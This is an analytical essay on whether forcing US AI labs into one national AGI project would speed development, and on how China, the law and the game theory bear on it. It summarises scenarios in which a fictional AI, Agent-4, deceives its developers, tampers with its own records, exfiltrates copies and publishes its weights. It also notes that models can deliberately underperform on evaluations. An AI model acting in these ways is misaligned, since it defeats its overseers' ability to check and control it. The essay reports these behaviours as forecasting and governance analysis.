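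Earlier crash programmes partly escaped this problem. Only a few congressional leaders knew what the Manhattan Project's money was for. NASA's spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing, but by then Apollo had paid for much of its equipment. Congress can also commit money for several years at once, as it did for semiconductor factories in the CHIPS Act of 2022. That would suit an AGI project better than annual votes, though a later Congress could still take back any unspent money.

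### Combining the two

A merged project could receive public money while still selling its models. The Intelsat-style plan and the European proposal mix public and private funds. If a project kept OpenAI's and Anthropic's current combined spending of about $185 billion a year and added an Apollo-sized budget, it would have 2.3 times as much money. With λ = 0.5, research would go about 1.5 times as fast if the money bought proportionally more research input, but scarce chips would make the real gain smaller.

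Sales could cover chips and running costs, which rise with demand, while multiyear appropriations pay for factories, power plants and secure sites that investors might not finance in time. Construction would then continue if sales fell, and research would not stop immediately if the legislature voted down funding. The utilities Schneier and Sanders propose would divide costs in a similar way, since users' fees would help pay for the computers.

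Selling models would conflict with some of the reasons for a merger. Customers want frequent releases, which would make it harder for the project to keep its abilities secret or slow down for safety. Revenue would also make the project less dependent on Congress, whose control of the budget is one of the few strong checks on the project. Congress could require the project to hand all its revenue to the Treasury and then vote on how much to give back, but then all the project's funding would depend on the annual vote again.

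## How rival countries would respond, and whether one developer would remain

If every American AI company merged, whoever paid for it, China's companies would still be separate. A single-developer model might then describe the United States well, but it would omit a competitor that could catch up with the American project, copy it or attack it.

### Using a lead to slow down

One argument for a merger is that pooling chips would speed up US development and widen the country's lead over China, letting it slow down and spend the extra months on safety once AI reached roughly human level. In Forethought's paper on a single Western project, Hadshar and Davidson accept this logic, since a country that is well ahead has less reason to race, but they list several reasons why the lead might not grow.

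China might merge its own developers too, perhaps more quickly and efficiently. It might also blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, or try harder to steal American model weights.

Suppose the United States is six months ahead and gains nine months from its merger. The last column assumes that it also loses six months to disruption from the merger, as in the earlier example of research running at half speed for a year.

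| Value of China's merger | American lead | American lead after disruption |
|---|---|---|
| No merger | 15 months | 9 months |
| 3 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 9 months | 3 months |
| 9 months | 6 months | None |

If both mergers go smoothly and each country reaches AGI nine months sooner as a result, the US lead stays at six months. The United States gains no extra time to pause, and everyone has less time to prepare.

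Even a 15-month lead is useful only if the project's leaders are willing to use it to slow down. Hadshar and Davidson point out that slowing down might be politically harder for a project founded to beat China, however far ahead it was. Its leaders would have to explain to Congress why slowing down was the best use of the lead.

### What China could pool

The value of a Chinese merger depends on how divided China's industry is. If compute grows by a factor of g = 3.4 a year, a pooling factor of k is worth ln k / ln g years of growth, which is about three months for k = 1.4, six for 1.8 and nine for 2.5.

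China's factor could be higher than any of these. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier champions in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. If the leading Chinese developer has a fifth of the country's research compute, which is only a guess, a full merger would give k = 5. That is more than the 3.4 estimated for the five American labs, so if both countries merged their labs, the American lead would shrink by nearly four months.

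But China would have far fewer chips to pool. The AI Futures Project's estimate suggests that it had 12% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. That would be 1.4–1.9 million H100-equivalents, about as much as OpenAI had alone. A merged Chinese project could therefore roughly match the largest American developer's compute if the American companies stayed separate. If the five American labs also merged, they would have 3.2 to 4.2 times as much compute as China, a lead equivalent to 11–14 months of compute growth.

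This comparison is rough, because China's total probably includes chips that do other work but may miss smuggled chips and those rented abroad.

### How far behind China is

In late 2026 the best Chinese models were probably seven months behind the best American ones, give or take a few months. Epoch AI puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

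Some measures show a much smaller gap between American and Chinese models, but even a small difference in scores can take months to make up. Stanford's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because the top American model led by only 2.7% in March (Business Today, 2026). If the best score rises by 5% a year, that lead is more than six months of progress. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the size of the gap also depends on which releases are compared, because models come out weeks or months apart.

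The gap between American and Chinese developers may be widening. American companies increasingly use AI to develop the next generation of models and have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), this is partly why the Chinese company Z.AI has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. A US rule that took effect on 19 November also restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely.

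For a country considering a pause, the current gap with China matters less than how quickly China would close it. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore separate what China develops itself from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. What it gets from the United States seems substantial. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese ones.

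If a merged project paused and stopped selling its models, China would have less to copy. In the earlier example, having less to copy lengthened a seven-month lead to nearly ten months, which would still allow the project to pause only for months rather than years.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing China to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. They do not defend those reasons. They accept them for the sake of argument and ask what follows:

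1. The first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. For this to happen, AI has to improve in a sudden leap, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. It also has to defeat nuclear deterrence.
2. Governments understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival.
3. A government that sees a rival close to superintelligence will therefore regard the rival's project as a threat to its existence, and may attack before the project is finished.
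4. The United States can avoid this danger only if China does not realise what is at stake, cannot tell how far the project has got, or expects to win the race itself.

None of these ways to avoid the problem helps much. If China does not realise what is at stake, it is not racing, and the United States has no reason to race either. The project would be very hard to hide because it would need enormous data centres, a lot of electricity and many well-known researchers. And China would expect to win only if the race were close, in which case the United States would have no lead to use for safety work.

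Better security does not solve the problem, because China can keep up if it can steal the project's work and has more reason to attack if it cannot. Katzke and Futerman add that a project that survived these threats might still lose control of its AI, or give the few people in charge too much power at home.

The trap is a problem for the plan to gain a lead and then pause. A wider lead makes a pause safer for the United States, but it also takes away China's hope of winning, and that hope was one of China's reasons not to attack.

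Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. With payoffs like these, even poor inspections would give each country enough confidence in the other to make holding back the better choice.

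The result depends heavily on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9 points, each country would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would not race before holding back itself. If it were worth more than 10 points, racing would be better whatever the other country did.

In another, much less encouraging example, Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders consider both outcomes equally bad, they will go ahead. To hold back, they would have to be at least 90% sure that China would not build it, which would require very good inspections.

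The case for restraint is therefore strongest if leaders believe racing is very dangerous even for the winner. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could recognise a superintelligence project because it would look different from civilian AI. That was easier to believe in 2024 than it is now, when companies use the same models to serve customers and to do AI research.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also expect China to act before an American project could win. They criticise the Manhattan Project proposal from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission because satellites could easily spot a desert compound full of AI chips, and because many of the top researchers there would have to be Chinese nationals. They argue that China would feel threatened whether the United States kept control of its superintelligence or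 lost it.

China might respond first by spying on the project, then by secretly corrupting training runs or making chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, and eventually bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of such attacks will deter any country from trying to get superintelligence on its own. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

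Moving the project underground would not protect it much. Underground data centres could take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and they would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

An attack that destroyed only part of the project could still matter. When compute grows 3.4-fold a year, losing half of the chips sets the project back about seven months, which is most of the time the merger gained in the earlier example. The project could make such an attack harder by spreading its chips across many sites, which is feasible for most research. But extreme security, as Katzke and Futerman note, encourages a project to put everything in one place.

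Deterrence works only if each side can tell what the other is doing. Hendrycks and colleagues favour covert sabotage partly because it resembles ordinary technical failure and so is less likely to start a war. But a government that mistakes sabotage for an ordinary failure will not learn that it should stop. China would also have to decide which projects were dangerous enough to attack, and it might attack too late or hit a data centre that was only serving customers.

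To make the standoff safer, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on what each stage of escalation means, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope the threat of sabotage will persuade countries to accept inspections, and perhaps jointly controlled off-switches.

In a takeoff model, successful deterrence would slow AI development in both countries. Deterrence could also fail and lead to war. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to escalate to war.

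### A US National Project

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a "US National Project" scenario in which the US government merges the AI companies, favours one of them or otherwise takes control of development. The government then automates AI research and tries to gain enough of an advantage to control AI worldwide. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause a catastrophe unless development changes course.

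Barnett and Scher agree that absorbing other developers could speed up the project and give it more "breathing room". But they list seven ways for it to fail:

- China overtakes it.
- Terrorists or rogue states get dangerous AI.
- Its progress provokes a war.
- It runs out of compute, or automated research speeds progress up less than expected.
- It builds AI that it cannot control.
- Its AI does not provide a decisive advantage.
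- Someone uses the AI to seize power, or the government cannot agree on how to use it.

If the project had a 90% chance of avoiding each of these risks, and they were independent, it would have only a 48% chance of avoiding them all. The risks are not really independent, and reducing one can increase another. For instance, a larger lead makes China less likely to overtake the project but may make war more likely.

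The project would also struggle to know how large its lead was. Barnett and Scher point out that developers can deliberately make a model do badly on tests, or lock some of its abilities behind a password. If American leaders thought they were 12 months ahead when they were only six months ahead, a nine-month pause would put them behind.

Barnett and Scher would prefer a worldwide halt, but they think a merger could make a halt simpler because the government would have fewer developers to coordinate. A ban on large training runs could also stop separate companies, though. The merged project could also switch from building superintelligence to designing the technology needed to enforce a halt.

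Stopping the American project would not stop China's. Barnett and Scher think the main safety problems might take years or decades to solve, so a lead of seven or even 15 months would be far too short without an agreement.

### One developer or two?

Whether a second merged project matters depends mainly on whether takeoff outlasts the leader's head start. With a seven-month lead and Davidson's median takeoff of 2.9 years, China would start its own takeoff when the United States was a fifth of the way through. If takeoff lasted six months, the American project would finish before China's began. A single-developer model would then describe the whole takeoff fairly well, unless China stole the American AI or attacked.

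If the United States and China each merged their own AGI projects just before takeoff, takeoff could be shorter and the leader's advantage larger. Suppose the United States leads by six months and takeoff would last twelve. Without the mergers, China would be halfway through takeoff when the United States finished. If pooling resources halved the length of takeoff in both countries, China would only just be starting at that point. The same six-month lead would be worth twice as much progress, and China would have more reason to act early.

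Two projects could also behave like one slow developer if their governments agreed on a common pace. Mergers might make such an agreement easier, because each government would control its country's only frontier project and inspectors would have fewer organisations to watch. A stalemate based on sabotage could also slow both projects, but it could end as soon as either government thought its project was safe from attack.

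The two national projects would race if takeoff lasted longer than one project's lead over the other, both governments thought the winner would dominate the loser, and neither could check what the other was doing. If both countries merged their developers today, a race would be the likelier result unless takeoff were very short, because the lead is about seven months and there is no agreement on inspections.

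## Forced mergers in scenario exercises and in law

Two national projects can race each other only if both governments can merge their own companies. Neither appears to have done so yet. The most detailed accounts of how such a merger might happen come from written scenarios and from tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies in an imagined crisis. The scenarios usually rely on the Defense Production Act (DPA), the American law that lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', but the act probably allows less than their writers assume.

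### The two mergers in *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, includes a Chinese merger and an American one, both involving fictional companies. The leading company is OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China.

In the scenario, China merges its developers first, in mid-2026, when it has about 12% of the world's AI compute and DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain. Officials who fear losing the race persuade the country's leader to nationalise AI research. At first the companies share only ideas, but by the end of the year they share model weights and divide work between their data centres. The joint project uses almost half of China's AI compute and gets more than 80% of its new chips. The other chips are scattered among small sites or used for tasks such as choosing what people see on social networks.

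China remains behind after the merger. By August 2027, Chinese spies have stolen one of OpenBrain's models and DeepCent has narrowed the gap to two months. But DeepCent advances at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has half as many chips.

The American government waits longer. In February 2027 tech executives advise the president that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". In August officials draw up a plan to give competitors' data centres to OpenBrain if the American lead is in danger.

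In one of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain slows down and loses its lead over DeepCent. OpenBrain's researchers catch their best model, Agent-4, deceiving them, so they shut it down and build a more transparent replacement. The replacement at first speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

In the scenario, the president uses the Defense Production Act (DPA) in November 2027 to close the AGI projects of OpenBrain's five leading American competitors and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, a pooling factor (k) of 2.5. American companies have about 70% of the total, but the writers assumed that much of the American compute left out of the merger would be in small clusters, in critical use or too hard to secure.

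A k of 2.5 is well below the 5.2–6.8 that chip data for the end of 2025 suggest for all American compute. The scenario leaves out more of the country's chips, and OpenBrain starts with a larger share than OpenAI had then (about 11–15%).

It is hard to tell how much the merger speeds up research. Between November and February, the research speedup from OpenBrain's AI rises from 20-fold to 200-fold. With λ = 0.5, 2.5 times as many chips would make research only 1.6 times as fast, so most of this improvement probably comes from better models. DeepCent's AI reaches 150-fold with a fifth of OpenBrain's compute, even though American cyberattacks are slowing the Chinese project. The merger helps OpenBrain regain the lead it gave up for safety, but only gradually.

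The merger also concentrates control. A committee of five to ten tech executives and five to ten officials, including the president, must approve changes to the AI's goals. Every member can read the others' conversations with the AI, which makes it harder for one member to use the AI against the rest. Some still fantasise about taking over the world. China faces a project with five times its compute and considers going to war, much as Katzke and Futerman's argument would predict. The writers stress that they are not recommending this ending.

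### Choosing which company gets the chips

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is the obvious company to receive the chips because it is clearly ahead. The choice is harder in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), where two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind OpenBrain.

NeuroMorph and Elaris merge voluntarily. Their chief executives have been discussing how to reach superintelligence before OpenBrain, and they go ahead with the merger after a leaked memo warns that OpenBrain's Agent-4 is misaligned. NeuroMorph's shareholders get 40% of the combined company, which keeps the Elaris name. Its chief executive becomes president, and the company settles on a single main model. Two close competitors can thus merge without the government forcing them to. Antitrust law could obstruct such a merger, but this part of the story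 does not mention it.

A few weeks later the United States falls behind China for the first time, and the president decides to pool the country's compute. The government chooses to have Elaris absorb OpenBrain, rather than the reverse, because Elaris's model looks more trustworthy. It uses the DPA to sell Elaris most of OpenBrain's compute. Elaris then runs more than 300,000 automated researchers and uses 20% of its compute for alignment and control.

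In this scenario, the government takes chips from the leading developer. Research could slow at first if the new owner's model is weaker. The choice also depends on safety tests that human scientists find ambiguous, partly because Agent-4 has tampered with its own records. If the government misread the tests, it could hand most of the country's chips to a company with a misaligned AI.

The merger also comes too late to leave a single developer. Agent-4 has already helped Chinese hackers steal a copy of the model and has sent other copies to data centres around the world. In early November it publishes its weights and offers its help to dozens of governments, so the number of serious competitors starts to grow just as the American companies merge.

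### *AI 2040*: limits instead of a merger

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a plan that does not merge the companies. The plan is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would also force AI companies to be more transparent and would spread power across more companies and countries.

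Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027* who also wrote part of the new scenario, explains the agreement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones. They then move nearly all of these chips to data centres that both sides can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. A country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion with them.

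Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek continue to train and sell models, but only up to a shared limit on capability. Both governments raise this limit at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they hold it at about the level of the most brilliant humans and use AIs at that level to work on alignment before raising it further.

Under such a limit, merging companies would hardly change the speed of takeoff. A company with four times as many chips would reach the limit sooner and then wait for the governments to raise it. The limit would also keep any company from getting far ahead. But two governments would control almost all of the world's AI chips, so the agreement would also move some power from the companies to those governments.

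Alexander argues that the agreement should not last for many decades, because relations between the two countries could break down, a secret project could catch up, and better algorithms would eventually make dangerous AI possible on ordinary hardware. He also thinks the monitoring technology would take another one or two years to develop, so a government facing a crisis tomorrow could not start with this plan.

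The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how governments would see what every chip is doing, but has almost nothing on how they would decide which uses to allow. This is a serious gap, because two rival governments without an agreed procedure could argue over every increase in the limit. The committee in *AI 2027* has worrying powers, but at least it is clear who makes the decisions.

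In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that the plan should also restrict the sharing of AI research. Others replied that the plan already tries to slow algorithmic progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

*AI 2040* also includes competing plans, which candidates debate in a fictional 2028 election. SmarterX lists them as an American-led coalition against China, strict safety rules that use up the country's lead, a lightly regulated race, and a worldwide ban.

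### Speed and concentration as separate questions

A fast takeoff can happen without concentrated development. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Centre for Future Generations, compares five possible futures by how fast AI advances and how concentrated its development is. In one, AI's abilities plateau. *AI 2027*, with its American merger, describes a fast takeoff with concentrated development, while *AI 2040* describes a slower one in which more developers remain.

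Özcan and colleagues consulted experts and combined different assumptions about the main uncertainties into consistent stories. They also got informal feedback from people who wrote other scenarios, including *AI 2027*. Similarities between scenarios may partly reflect writers reading and advising each other, so they are weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

### What players do in tabletop exercises

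In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the United States, China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, every team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort, and it can keep these choices secret.

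Most games had 8 to 12 players, from universities, think tanks, AI companies and insurers. At least 39 games included people working in or training for AI development or governance. Many players came from groups that already worried about AI risk, so they may have been more willing than real officials to take drastic action.

In most games, governments competed through their countries' companies by funding them, buying their services or forming partnerships with them. Governments competed directly in "a large minority of games", which often required nationalisation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues use "nationalisation" for public-private partnerships as well as full takeovers, so full mergers were probably less common. Players found full nationalisation easier in China and partnerships easier in the United States.

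Players used this control both to race and to cooperate. Companies seldom slowed down together unless a government made them, and even then deception was common. More often, each country's companies sided with their own government. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked to stop the other from finishing. Several teams often built the most advanced AI on the same final turn, so consolidation within a country did not leave only one developer in the world.

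The research organisation RAND runs shorter exercises, where players act as senior national security officials advising the president. Girven, writing for RAND's team, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios over about a year. The players were policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Together they spent more than 1,400 hours playing, which works out to about 13 people per two-hour session. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the centre has now run hundreds of simulations.

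*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and a leading American company then says it has reached AGI and asks for government help. Players often wanted to invest in AI companies, relax energy regulations and give the companies access to sensitive or classified data. The report's main findings do not include merging the companies.

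Players disagreed about how drastically to respond. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted stronger action, even if the government had to bypass its usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players also wanted the government to be able to check the company's claim, which any president would need to do before giving that company other companies' chips.

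The lack of mergers in RAND's findings is only weak evidence that real officials would avoid them. Players discuss options that their imaginary staff have prepared, and two hours leaves little time to invent others. The outcomes of the AI Futures Project's exercises also depend on the instructions. In one version, the American government is unusually competent and worried about extinction, and leads an international pause. In another, China's government has those qualities. Players' accounts of individual games do not show how often mergers happen.

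Tabletop exercises can show which moves informed people consider plausible and what obstacles those moves face. They cannot show how much a merger speeds up research, because the designers decide that beforehand. In Intelligence Rising, a fixed "technology tree" sets the order of discoveries, a facilitator decides how well each nationalisation works, and a dice roll often determines whether the final AI is safe. A merged team may win because the rules favour pooling resources.

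Even the frequency of mergers is uncertain. The three facilitators helped design the game and wrote the study, and they filled in reports after only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge these limits and add that facilitators handled nationalisation differently, so some players may have found a takeover easier than others.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Production Act (DPA) might allow the government to create a centralised AGI project. The act lets the president make companies accept contracts that are "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense" and control the distribution of materials. It also covers services and facilities, which could include cloud computing and data centres.

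The government could use these powers to order computing time from several companies and give it to one of them. Permanently transferring most of a company's chips to a competitor would be much harder to justify, and would go far beyond familiar uses of the act, such as getting medical supplies faster during the pandemic. Even the act's best-known use for AI was modest. In 2023 the Biden administration used it to make developers report large training runs.

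The act also does not cover everything a merger would pool. Its power to compel contracts excludes employment contracts, so the government could not use it to make researchers join the new project. The act was written mainly for physical goods, and companies would probably dispute whether it covers their model weights and research secrets. It does not clearly allow the government to ban AI research, although a company that lost most of its chips could not do much frontier work.

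In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. The Defense Production Act (DPA) at the time included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. A president who wanted to take over AI companies, rather than order services from them, would probably need a new law.

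*AI 2027* avoids much of this problem by having the competitors' chief executives agree to the merger. They accept token payments for their compute and don't sue, and in return they and many of their staff get positions in the merged project. *AI 2027* warns in a note that the plan would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the executives resisted.

A fair price would be much higher. The four American labs closest to OpenAI had about 4.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At the hardware prices Berg and Ho used, which work out to about $45,000 per H100, those chips would cost about $200 billion. Newer chips do the same work for less, but the labs have bought and rented many more since then. Much of this hardware belongs to cloud companies, so the labs' executives could not agree to sell it on their own.

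They might not be free to accept token payments for the rest either. Anthropic has had public shareholders since November 2026, and those shareholders could sue directors who gave away its most valuable assets. In *AI 2027*, the competitors have fallen behind and get a share of power in return for giving up. A company nearly level with the leader would have more to lose.

A lawsuit could last longer than a short takeoff. In *AI 2027*, only three months pass between the merger and an AI that speeds up research 200-fold. If a court blocked the transfer for those three months, the merger would have no effect when it mattered most. If the court instead let the government keep the chips during the case, the companies might win too late to undo the result.

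The DPA is better suited to voluntary cooperation. It lets the government sponsor agreements between companies for national defence and gives the participants some protection from antitrust law. Companies could use such an agreement to pool safety research or share chips without fully merging, and each could keep its own managers and models.

### The 2026 dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 came close to testing the Defense Production Act (DPA). On 27 February the newsletter ExoBrain (2026) reported that the company had until the end of the day to allow unrestricted military use of its Claude models. Amodei responded with a public letter, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead of using the DPA as it had threatened.

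The two measures were hard to reconcile, because using the DPA would have meant treating Claude as essential to national defence, while the designation meant treating its maker as a danger to military suppliers. The Pentagon chose the designation, which left open whether the DPA can make an AI company change its terms of service.

A merger would require far more of Anthropic than changing its terms for one customer, so the dispute makes it doubtful that a company that is doing well would agree to merge as easily as companies do in *AI 2027*. But executives who expected to lose important contracts might agree to a merger that no court would have forced on them.

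### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump's Super Intelligence Force has no AI laboratory of its own and is less like a national AGI project than its name suggests. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes it as a task force that coordinates federal work on AI and reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Clayton leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office.

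According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on the risks, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models.

The task force's most practical job is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and other problems. Its leaders told the companies that they would not tolerate late reports. Through such a system, the government could eventually learn which company is ahead and which models seem unsafe. The president needs this kind of information in both scenarios with an American merger. But the task force is building on an accord that AI executives signed voluntarily in September, and it did not discuss any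 new laws or rules at its first meeting. The 120 days end on 12 February 2027.
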